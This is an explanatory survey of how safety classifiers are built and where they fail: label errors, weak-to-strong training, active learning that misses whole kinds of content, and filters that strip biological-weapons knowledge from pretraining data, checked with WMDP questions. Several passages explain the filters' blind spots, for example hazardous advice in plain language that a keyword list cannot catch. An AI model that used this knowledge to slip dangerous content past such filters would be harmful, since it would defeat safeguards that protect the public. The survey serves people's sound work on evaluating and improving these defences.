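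Random errors by the volunteers do little harm here because, by the first formula, they lower every candidate's score without changing the ranking. Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose the volunteers misread one kind of question, which makes up 10% of the sample, and label everything else correctly. Model A judges that kind correctly, and model B shares the volunteers' misreading. On those questions, A is scored as wrong and B as right.

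| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the misread 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Correct on the other 90% | 95% | 92% |
| True accuracy | 95.5% | 82.8% |
| Agreement with the volunteers | 85.5% | 92.8% |

The developers would choose model B, which is worse on both kinds of question, because it makes the same mistake as the volunteers. The same could happen when a team adjusts a labeller's prompt until the labeller's answers match the experts'.

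Each further step can add more misses. Suppose there are 100 harmful documents, and the experts recognise 75 because they overlook the transcripts. The model labeller also misses ten documents that aren't in English, which leaves 65. The small classifier trained on its labels misses five very long ones, which leaves 60. Measured against the previous step, the labeller's recall is 87% and the classifier's is 92%. The true recall is the product of the three steps, 60% (0.75 × 0.87 × 0.92), but a team that tests its final classifier only against the labeller will report 92%.

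Some systems also copy one decision to many items. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large-scale example. Policy experts at Google tried various prompts on a small labelled dataset and picked the best, which engineers then tuned further. The system selected about 400,000 of the previous 30 days' 400 million ad images for a large model to review, then copied the model's decision on each image to others that looked nearly the same. Copying doubled the number of ads labelled as violations, so about half of those ads were labelled without being reviewed themselves.

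By the team's measures, the method labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with better precision, and helped to remove more than 15% of views of image ads that violated the policy. But copying a label to similar images can turn a random error into a systematic one. Suppose a reviewer makes random errors on 5% of images, and there are 1,000 clusters of 20 similar images. If the reviewer judges every image separately, about 1,000 labels are wrong, but they are scattered, and the majority in each cluster is almost certainly right. If the reviewer judges one image per cluster and the system copies the label to the rest, about 1,000 labels are still wrong, but they fill about 50 whole clusters. A classifier trained on these copied labels would learn the errors, whereas it could average out the scattered ones.

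The difference is probably smaller when the reviewer is a model, since a model that mislabels one image will often mislabel its near-duplicates. How the images are selected may matter more. Qiao and colleagues' system picked candidates that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or scored highly on older models. It then used the new labels, including the copied ones, in the next round of selection. The system could indefinitely fail to select a new kind of violation from a new account, so the reviewing model would never label it.

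### Whether a strong model copies a weaker labeller

A chain can also gain accuracy if the model being trained has already learned things that its labeller hasn't. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained a model of roughly GPT-4's ability (the student) on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability (the teacher). According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student recovered a substantial part of the gap between the two, even though its training only rewarded it for matching the teacher. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%, which is possible if the two models are right about different things.

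Researchers have since proposed several explanations for how a student can outperform its teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in simple mathematical models that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for parts the teacher cannot represent. In other accounts, the student does better because its training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors, or because it sees too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the expected gain to how far the student and teacher disagree, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would gain nothing.

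For safety classifiers, it matters most which of the teacher's errors the student drops. Suppose a teacher mislabels 10% of items, with 6% being scattered errors and 4% being errors on one recognisable kind of item. A student that averages out the scattered errors and copies the rest will be 96% accurate, compared with the teacher's 90%, but it will still make all of the systematic errors despite the large improvement.

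*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The teacher learns from a small labelled set in which one group is rare, such as birds photographed against an unusual background, and may learn to rely on the background. The student then learns from the teacher's labels for a larger set of unlabelled images. In the paper's mathematical model, the student always beats the teacher if the rare group has the same share in both sets and there are enough unlabelled images. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than the teacher, however many images it gets. In the simplest version of the model, if the rare group makes up 40% of the labelled set, 10% of the unlabelled set and half of the test set, the part of the student's error that comes from the imbalance is nine times the teacher's.

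Their experiments on four image datasets mostly agree. When the teacher had learned from imbalanced data and the unlabelled images were equally imbalanced, students beat their teachers on average in all four datasets. But the students' advantage shrank as the unlabelled set became more balanced. In one of the datasets, ImageNet-9, the imbalanced labelled set had no examples from the rare group, which is a coverage gap. For text, this probably means that adding lecture transcripts to the unlabelled set may not help if the model labeller has never learned to judge them, because the student just receives more of the labeller's bad guesses.

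Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using an objective that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less heavily. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons.

These results are encouraging for cases where examples are scarce, but less informative about cases where labels are wrong. In the mathematical model, the original labels are correct apart from random noise, and the teacher does badly on the rare group because it was trained on too few examples of it. If experts had consistently mislabelled that group, only the student's earlier training could correct the errors.

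In most of the pipelines described so far, a large model labels the data and a small model is the final classifier. Liu and colleagues cite five studies in which training a weaker student on a stronger teacher's outputs reduced accuracy on minority groups. Training the small classifier is therefore more likely to worsen detection of rare kinds of harmful content than to improve it.

### Methods that correct for label errors

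If a team knows its labellers' error rates, it can use them in training. Natarajan and colleagues describe two methods. The first gives more weight to harmful labels when labellers miss many harmful items, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. The second changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Suppose labellers miss 30% of harmful documents (*a* = 0.3) and never label a harmless one harmful (*b* = 0). An example labelled harmless keeps its ordinary penalty. An example labelled harmful gets its ordinary penalty minus 0.3 times the penalty for the opposite label, all divided by 0.7. For a truly harmful document, the average penalty over the labels it could receive then equals the penalty for a correct label.

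*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most such methods need the error rates, and that estimating them requires further assumptions, some clean labels, or repeated labels. Its own method aims to work without knowing the rates. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) estimates the rates from the noisy data alone and then reweights the examples. By the formula above, a certainly harmless document has an observed probability of *b* and a certainly harmful one has 1 − *a*, so the lowest and highest observed probabilities give both rates.

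When experts mislabel only the transcripts, this estimate fails without warning. The lowest observed probability is 0 and the highest, among harmful papers, is 1, so it puts both error rates at zero even though the experts missed a quarter of all harmful documents.

Another approach is to find and remove individual labels that seem wrong. *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) compares two such methods. Confident Learning splits the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and flags labels in the remaining part that contradict the model's confident predictions. Dataset Cartography tracks a single model over repeated passes through the data and looks for examples that it persistently fails to learn. Both methods rely on a wrong label differing from the labels of similar examples.

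| Method | What it relies on | If experts mark every harmful transcript harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold, weighted loss or corrected loss | One error rate for each class | Transcripts still pass |
| Importance reweighting | The same, plus documents whose class is certain | Estimated error rates are zero |
| Confident Learning | Similar examples with correct labels | The model agrees with the wrong labels |
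| Dataset Cartography | Wrong labels that are hard to learn | The wrong labels are easy to learn |

Removal has had mixed results even on ordinary errors. Shevchenko and Bruches tried both methods on three sets of Russian text and measured F1-macro, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. Both methods lowered the score on the two larger sets, which had 49,123 and 8,524 training examples. On the smallest, with 2,337, Confident Learning removed 35% of the examples and raised the score from 0.644 to 0.658. That gain amounts to roughly four more correct answers on a test set of about 290 examples, so it could be chance, although they call it significant. Removing the same number of examples at random cut the score to 0.523, which is better evidence that the method found real problems.

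The result on the middle set, where the task was to judge whether sentences are acceptable Russian, is more worrying for safety work. Unacceptable sentences were the rarer class, yet they made up 82% of what Confident Learning removed and 94% of what Dataset Cartography removed. In a seed set where harmful examples are the minority, filtering with the same tendency would remove many of the examples that experts worked hardest to find. A team with so few examples would do better to send the suspicious ones back to the experts than to delete them automatically.

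## Can active learning find what the seed set left out?

To fill a coverage gap, experts need to label new documents chosen from the millions available. Active learning uses the current classifier to help choose them. This can greatly reduce the number of labels a team needs, but a classifier trained on an incomplete seed set may also direct the experts away from the missing content.

### The loop and its selection rules

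Active learning runs in rounds:

1. Experts label a small starting set, which has to include some examples of the target class.
2. The team trains a classifier on those labels.
3. A selection rule picks a batch of documents from a large unlabelled pool, usually with the help of the classifier.
4. Experts label the batch, and the team adds it to the training set.
5. The team retrains the classifier and goes back to step 3, until the labelling budget runs out.

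The methods differ mainly in step 3. The simplest rule, least confidence, picks the documents whose scores are closest to 0.5. *D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023) lists two other common measures of uncertainty, but with only two classes all three pick the same documents.

*Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) uses a toy example to show why such labels can be so useful. Suppose the documents lie along a line, with every harmless one before every harmful one, and the task is to find the boundary. A label for the middle document rules out half the line, a label for the middle of what remains rules out half of that, and so on. About 20 labels chosen this way locate the boundary as precisely as a million random ones.

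Disagreement rules compare several classifiers and pick the documents on which they differ most. One method, BALD, gets these classifiers from a single network by running it repeatedly with different parts randomly switched off. Other versions compare separate models, as *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) does to find difficult images.

Coverage rules select documents by position rather than score. They treat each document as a point in the classifier's internal representation of the text, where similar documents lie close together. The best-known rule, Core-Set, repeatedly picks the document farthest from any that the team has already labelled or selected.

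In *Discriminative Active Learning*, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) proposed a different way to find unfamiliar documents. They train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, and pick those it most confidently classifies as unlabelled. If the labelled set represented the pool well, the discriminator would be unable to tell the two apart. The top 100 documents might all be alike, so the method picks a few at a time, treats them as labelled and retrains the discriminator before picking more. The discriminator doesn't use the harmful and harmless labels, so no expert is needed until the batch is complete.

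Core-Set and discriminative active learning both spread labels across the pool, but they differ in how often they pick unusual documents. Core-Set picks many documents from sparse regions, because those documents are far from the rest. Discriminative active learning is designed to keep the ratio of labelled to unlabelled documents the same everywhere, so in theory it picks more from dense regions.

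### How a gap can survive round after round

Least confidence has a weakness that Dasgupta illustrates with four groups of documents on a line. Calling the two labels harmless and harmful, the groups are:

| Position on the line | Share of documents | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Harmless |
| Second | 5% | Harmful |
| Third | 5% | Harmless in the left half, harmful in the right half |
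| Fourth | 45% | Harmful |

The classifier flags every document to the right of a single cut-off. The best cut-off lies between the first and second groups and gets only the left half of the third group wrong, an error of 2.5%. But a random starting set of ten documents has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of coming entirely from the two large groups. The first cut-off then falls near the middle of the line, in the third group, and least confidence selects documents only from that group. The classifier settles on a cut-off there and fails to flag the entire second group, an error of 5%. More labels don't help, because the rule never selects a document from the second group.

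The same thing can happen with the lecture transcripts from the earlier example, where a corpus of 100 million documents includes 25,000 harmful transcripts and the seed set has none. Suppose the classifier gives all of these transcripts a score of 0.02. Every document that scores between 0.02 and 0.98 is closer to 0.5 and comes first in the queue. If those documents make up 1% of the corpus, a million of them are ahead of the transcripts. At 100 labels a round, the experts would reach the transcripts after 10,000 rounds, unless retraining happened to raise the transcripts' scores.

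Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains that people check a system's answer when it is unsure, for example, whether a photo shows a cat, but not when it is sure. Its confident errors are therefore "unknown unknowns". Attenberg and Provost observed this failure inside a rare target class in 2011 and warned that overall scores hide it.

Dasgupta also describes a solution. The method compares every classifier that fits the labels so far and requests a label for any document on which any of them disagree. In the example, any cut-off between the two large groups fits the first labels. Some of those cut-offs flag the second group and others don't, so the method sends documents from that group to the experts. This is hard to reproduce with a modern language model, because an enormous range of classifiers would fit a few hundred labels. BALD compares only variants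 of one trained network, so it detects no disagreement if all of them confidently reject transcripts.

Random sampling doesn't have this blind spot, but it is slow. Only one document in 4,000 in this corpus is a harmful transcript, so experts would have to read about 12,000 random documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Where active learning has saved labels

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier is an early example of how much faster active learning can find harmful content than random sampling. Markov and colleagues began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, used it to score 500,000 samples of real traffic, then labelled about 2,000 of those samples and added them to the training set. They ran the procedure once with active selection and once with random selection. About 40% of the actively selected samples had at least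 one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the actively selected samples and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 examples in a batch of 2,000 instead of fewer than one. The classifier also improved more in every category with active selection.

OpenAI's active selection combined random samples, samples the current model scored highly, and samples it scored near 0.5. Only the random samples could reliably include content that the model confidently passed. If a quarter of each batch were random, that quarter would bring in about 17 undesired samples a round, and a kind that makes up 2% of undesired content would appear about once every three rounds. Limited computing power kept the team from trying to select for diversity. The team also reported results only by category, which doesn't show whether the new labels filled gaps within a category,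 such as threats in unfamiliar slang.

Google has reported much larger reductions in training data. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method for finding ads that break a policy, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large number of ads from a written definition. The method then groups similar ads, separately for each label. Where a clickbait group and a harmless group overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritises those that cover a wider range of ads. The team uses some of the expert labels to train the model and the rest to test it, then repeats the process.

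The experiments compared two small Gemini models on two tasks. One version of each model learned from about 100,000 crowdworker labels, and the other from between 250 and 450 expert labels. The scores are Cohen's kappa, and the model scores measure agreement with experts:

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
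| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model did much better with a few hundred expert labels than with 100,000 labels. The smaller one did about equally well with both, so it still needed far fewer labels. But every model stopped improving well before it agreed with the experts as often as they agreed with one another.

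The small sets had both better labels and more carefully chosen ads. The experiment didn't include a comparison using a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from active learning. Krause and Chang say that the labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably, which suggests that label quality mattered a great deal.

The test examples came from the same selection process as the training examples, so the scores measure performance on confusing ads rather than on ordinary traffic. Actively chosen labels can't serve as an unweighted test set, because the selection rule over-represents some kinds of item. The test sets were also small. With about 150 examples, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of very roughly 0.15 either way, as large as the gain on the harder task.

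The method can also miss a whole region of harmful ads. If the first model labels them all harmless, there is no overlap in that region and the experts see none of those ads. This risk may be smaller than with a classifier trained only on its seed set, since a language model has broad knowledge from its earlier training. But the published results can't confirm that, because any such ads would be missing from the test too.

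Some of the savings may also disappear when the team replaces the model. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, 2019) found that new models trained on data chosen for an earlier model did not consistently beat models trained on randomly sampled data. This matters for safety teams because they often keep expert labels for years and change classifiers more frequently.

### A test with part of the class left out

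Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether active learning fills gaps in the seed set's coverage. They left a known part of the target class out of the seed set, then measured how much of it the final classifier could find.

In the harder of their two tasks, the target class was hate speech directed at a religious group, and it made up 1.34% of 31,587 social media comments. The starting set had 50 comments from outside the target class and 50 from within it, all targeting Muslims. The classifier therefore started with no examples of hate speech against Jews, Christians or the five other groups in the data. The other task used news articles from the AG News collection. Its target class was World and Sports articles, reduced to 1% of the total, and the starting set contained World articles but no Sports articles.

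Silcock and Löwe ran each experiment for ten rounds of 100 labels and repeated it 25 times with different starting sets. They compared random sampling with eight active learning strategies, all using the same small language model, DistilRoBERTa. Besides the four rules described above, they tested BADGE, which selects documents that are both uncertain and different from one another, and contrastive active learning, which selects documents that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions. The last two were variants of discriminative active learning designed to balance the selection between documents the classifier flags and documents it passes.

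The table gives average results. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Strategy | Recall, hate speech against omitted groups | Recall, hate speech against Muslims | F1, hate speech | Recall, omitted Sports articles | F1, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
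| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
| Contrastive | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
| Discriminative | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Discriminative, balanced batch | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Discriminative, balanced pool | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

On AG News, the gap in the seed set hardly mattered. Every active strategy found at least 86% of the Sports articles, and even did better on Sports than on World. Sports articles seem easy to recognise after a few examples.

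Least-confidence sampling found 2% of the hate speech against the omitted groups, random sampling found 17% and discriminative active learning found 55%. Six of the eight active strategies did worse than random sampling. Discriminative active learning found hate speech against the omitted groups about as well as it found hate speech against Muslims, which suggests that it had largely removed the effect of the lopsided seed set.

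Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure of least-confidence sampling to confident rejection, and the comments it selected partly support this explanation. Only 39% of the hateful comments it picked targeted the omitted groups, compared with 64% of the hateful comments in the pool. But it still picked about 27 comments targeting those groups. Random sampling would be expected to pick only about eight, yet it produced a classifier with much higher recall.

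In the control experiment, the starting set included hate speech against all the groups, yet least confidence still found only 5% of the target class. The coverage gap alone therefore can't explain the 2%, and the method seems to have done badly on this task for some other reason too. One possible reason is that a training set full of borderline comments produces a classifier that rarely flags anything. The results use each classifier's yes-or-no decisions, so a lower threshold might have narrowed the differences.

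The success of discriminative active learning is also only partly understood. Of the 1,000 comments it selected, 94 were hate speech against the omitted groups, about twelve times as many as random sampling would be expected to find. The method is designed to sample evenly across the pool, which doesn't explain such a large excess. Perhaps the classifier's internal representation already separated these comments from ordinary ones, even though the classifier scored them as acceptable. But Core-Set also used the classifier's internal representation, and it found no more of this hate speech than random sampling did. Silcock and Löwe say their experiments do not explain the difference between the two methods.

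Even the best results were poor by practical standards. Precision on the hate speech task was below 0.2 for every strategy and roughly 0.1 with discriminative active learning, which means about nine in ten flagged comments were false alarms. That would be unacceptable in an automatic filter, but experts could still usefully search the flagged comments, since only 1.4% of test comments were in the target class.

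### Why F1 hid the difference

F1 did expose the failure of least confidence, which scored 0.06. But it barely separated discriminative active learning from random sampling, which found less than a third as much of the omitted hate speech. The formula shows why:

F1 = 2 × items correctly flagged / (all items flagged + all items in the target class)

The test set had 110 comments in the target class, 47 against Muslims and 63 against the omitted groups. The table below uses round numbers close to the average results:

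| | Random sampling | Discriminative |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 310 | 640 |
| Correctly flagged, against Muslims | 23 of 47 | 25 of 47 |
| Correctly flagged, against omitted groups | 11 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The second classifier finds 24 more hateful comments against the omitted groups, but it also flags about twice as many comments overall. The extra false alarms cancel out the gain in F1.

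F1 can also hide a gap when precision is good and the missing part is small. Suppose a target class has 1,000 items, 50 of which are of a kind missing from the seed set. A classifier that finds 850 of the other 950 and none of the 50, with 150 false positives, has an F1 of 0.85. If it also found 45 of the missing 50, its F1 would rise only to about 0.88. A team choosing between two classifiers could easily dismiss that difference as noise.

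Silcock and Löwe could measure the difference only because their data came with labels for each religious group. A team building a safety classifier doesn't know what its seed set lacks, so it can't calculate recall on the missing part.

They acknowledge limits to their results. The gap mattered in only one of two datasets, and they tested one classifier and one labelling budget, using only English text. A real keyword search would probably produce a less extreme starting set than one in which every example comes from a single group. Some groups were also tiny, with just one test comment about Mormons. All 25 runs used the same hate speech test set, so the averages depend heavily on those 63 comments.

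Discriminative active learning is currently the best-supported choice for a rare and loosely defined class. On AG News, it scored lower than least confidence (0.63 against 0.73). The early rounds may help a team choose a method, because if experts reject most of what the classifier flags, its scores are probably a poor guide to what they should label next. On AG News, 50–60% of the unlabelled documents that the classifier placed in the target class belonged there, compared with about 10% on hate speech.

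Another option is to divide the pool into clusters of similar documents and take some from each. In a set of hate speech sorted by target, Hassan and Alikhani found that one round of uncertainty sampling picked more than 25 examples aimed at Jews and fewer than five aimed at people of colour. Their method gives more labels to clusters where the classifier makes more errors. With 50 labels to share between two clusters, one with a 10% error rate and one with 40%, it would assign 10 to the first and 40 to the second. The method doubled the number of examples aimed at people of colour. But the team has to measure the error rates on documents that already have labels, and Hassan and Alikhani used about 500 of these, more than the method's whole training budget. If those documents leave out the same kind of example as the seed set, the measured error rates won't show that it needs more labels.

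### Looking for missing kinds on purpose

If an expert suspects that lecture transcripts are missing, searching for lectures is far quicker than waiting for an algorithm to find them. A few hours might produce the 50 examples that could largely fill the gap. But it is hard to know what to search for, and even a sensible search can introduce bias, as Silcock and Löwe show with news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous, while "birth control" seems precise but mostly finds articles about Catholic views. Several experts with different backgrounds would probably leave fewer gaps than one expert with a long list of keywords, provided each lists the kinds of text to look for before seeing the others' lists.

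A team can also pay people to find the classifier's confident errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find cases that a model got wrong with high confidence, and paid more for worse errors. Many of the errors were systematic, which makes them more useful than isolated mistakes because finding one can reveal a whole category of missing examples. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that rewarded people for finding images that then-current models misclassified.

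People asked to find a classifier's errors look for documents it labels confidently but wrongly, which least-confidence sampling tends to pass over. What they find still depends on what they can imagine, and a team needs rules to stop them from submitting the same trick repeatedly. The search is also harder to arrange for weapons-related content, because qualified people are scarce and a public contest would itself be a risk. The number of errors they find is a poor measure of how common those errors are.

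OpenAI used its own staff for a similar purpose and found a fault in the opposite direction. Its classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. Markov and colleagues wrote new examples to correct such faults.

Synthetic examples are useful when a team knows what is missing but can't find enough of it. The lecture and exam versions of biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* are one example. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) combined synthetic examples with active learning in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*. They chose Reddit posts about risky situations, had a person label each one, and asked GPT-3.5 for five variations with the same label. Out of 100 posts per strategy, taking the most uncertain posts from each cluster found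 five emergencies, random sampling found two, and Core-Set found none. With the variations added, the best classifier had an F1 of 0.715 using the cluster method and 0.66 using random sampling. In contrast to Lowell's result, the new data also helped models that weren't used to choose it, although all of them were fairly similar small language models.

The variations turned each selected post into six training examples. Five emergencies became 30, but if the selection had found no emergencies, the variations could not have added any. An incorrect human label would have become six incorrect labels. The variations could also change a post's meaning. One post asked where to get pens containing a nerve agent antidote, and a variation asked how to get an EpiPen for severe allergies, which is arguably a medical question rather than an emergency.

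Markov and colleagues had mixed results with machine-written examples. These helped them start on self-harm, for which they found little public data, and later add to rare categories. But performance fell when they generated twice as many examples as were in their existing training set and labelled them automatically.

They also compared synthetic examples with labelled samples of real traffic. The scores below summarise precision and recall across all thresholds, from 0 to 1, on a test set drawn from that traffic:

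| Training data | Self-harm | Hate | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| With 60,000 labelled traffic samples also added | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples targeted known weaknesses, especially the classifier's tendency to label mentions of some groups as hateful. They improved performance on hate but did little for self-harm, and performance on graphic violence got worse. Real traffic improved performance in all three categories by much more, probably because it contained longer texts and formats that were rare in the public datasets and that nobody had thought to include in the synthetic examples.

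## What happens when such a classifier removes dangerous knowledge from pretraining data?

A pretraining filter has to sort every kind of text published online, even if its seed set contains only one or two kinds. The consequences are easiest to trace in *Deep Ignorance*, which describes each stage of a biology filter and the language models trained on the filtered data.

### From expert papers to a keyword list

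O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from 15,231 of the hazardous papers in their seed set, the WMDP collection. Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialist terms from each paper, with instructions to prefer terms that rarely appear outside scientific writing. It then classified each term, on its own, as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. Finally, to remove terms too common in ordinary biology, the team kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers. The finished list had 6,178 terms, ranging from the names of particular viruses to terms as broad as "bioinformatics".

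The list flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. In the stricter version of the filter, flagged documents leave the corpus at once. In the other version, the classifier checks them first. The team tested the list on held-back documents:

| Test documents | Recall of the list | Precision of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Expert papers and their rewritten versions | 98.0% | 58.3% |
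| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 98.2% | 44.0% |

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 98% and 44% figures to the classifier, but they describe the keyword list. The classifier was added to reduce the list's false alarms, so its precision ought to be higher than the list's.

The 98% recall also doesn't show what share of hazardous web documents the list catches. Llama labelled only web documents that the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to catch every one of them in the test. The published counts support this. If the list flagged all 1,027 hazardous and all 6,637 harmless web documents in the test set, recall would be 98.2% and precision 44.0%, exactly as reported.

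Precision on the real corpus was probably much lower than 44%, because 36% of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than in the corpus. Llama classified only 11% of the flagged web documents in its sample as hazardous. If that sample was typical, around 3.9 million of the 34.5 million documents that the list flagged in the main corpus were hazardous by Llama's standard, and the strict filter also removed the other 30 million. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of the corpus, which is also about 3.9 million documents.

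Recall on the real corpus depends on the 375 million documents that the list passed. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters on the corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would be very hard. Even a tiny hazardous share among the passed documents could matter:

| Hazardous share of passed documents | Hazardous documents missed | True recall of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 | 99% |
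| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

The case in the last row seems unlikely for technical writing, because it is hard to explain virology without using two of the 6,178 virology terms on the list. It is more plausible for advice in everyday language, which a list of terms from scientific papers is poorly suited to catch.

### Three ways to widen the seed set

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers may do badly on other kinds of text, so they added the rewritten papers and the web documents labelled by Llama. They also added documents from other subjects.

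The rewritten papers change the format but keep the facts, and the prompts for the lecture and article versions also told the model to keep all the technical terminology and data. A real lecturer might describe a mutation as "the change that helps it spread", but a lecture generated from these prompts would keep the mutation's name. The new versions therefore help the classifier more with the format of a lecture or an exam than with informal vocabulary.

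The classifier's training set included documents from other subjects (offensive cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law), all as examples of text to keep. These should stop the classifier from treating text as hazardous biology just because it is technical, but they cannot help it recognise new kinds of hazardous text.

The web documents added the most variety. But because they had all passed through the keyword list first, they were unlikely to include hazardous pages written in plain language. The classifier could not learn about such pages from this sample, and it would never score them in the full filter anyway.

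Llama's labels may also have introduced a systematic error. Llama was prompted to label borderline documents hazardous and to lean the same way for technical text about COVID. Among the documents the team examined that the finished filter had removed, false positives about the pandemic were common, and some were not technical at all. One was a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant, and another was a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The COVID instruction may have contributed, but the very low threshold and the many coronavirus terms on the keyword list could have produced the same errors.

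Long harmless documents were especially likely to be removed by mistake. The classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the team divided long documents into parts and removed the whole document if any part scored above the threshold. If each part of a harmless document had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with ten parts would have a 9.6% chance of being removed.

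### A benchmark written from the removed papers

O'Brien and colleagues measured success with WMDP's biology questions, which are four-way multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Some can be answered without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% by chance. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a second format with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives.

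The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The final training phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific text.

| Filter | 868 multiple-choice questions | 1,076 separate-answer questions | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
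| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

In the separate-answer format, filtering cut scores to about chance. In the multiple-choice format, filtering removed 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. With 868 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences between these filters are too small to rank them. Adding the classifier kept millions of documents from being removed, with no clear loss of protection on this benchmark.

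The seed set includes the papers behind the benchmark's questions, so the filter learned to find documents like those papers. The same questions then measured whether the filter had worked. The benchmark's makers have not said which paper each question came from.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that scores near chance imply high recall, which is reasonable for the facts in these papers. A model can learn a fact from a textbook or a web page as well as from the original paper, so if many such sources had slipped through, the model would probably have learned some of the answers.

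The benchmark can't detect knowledge that nobody wrote a question about, and the other tests had the same limitation. The team tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, and found them far more resistant to this than models with earlier safeguards. That text came from the same papers, as did the abstracts behind another 1,000 test questions, which the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A practical trick that appears only in forum posts could therefore reach the model without changing any of these results.

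### A better test score, but a worse filter

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they had a language model write some. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP's questions from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests. The harmless ones were the ordinary version's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

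On this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples had an F1 of 0.94. The team then trained language models from scratch on data filtered either by the smaller model alone or by the smaller model followed by Claude. The smaller model worked better alone. The two-step filter failed to reduce harmful knowledge, and models trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

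The slight increase could be due to chance or to the documents the team added to keep the filtered and unfiltered datasets the same size. The failure to reduce the score is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the artificial ones, and that a prompt may not convey a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. The test documents were also all answers to exam questions, written by the same model that the top-scoring classifier was built on. Telling answers about weapons from answers about school science is probably much easier than judging a long web page that mentions a pathogen in passing.

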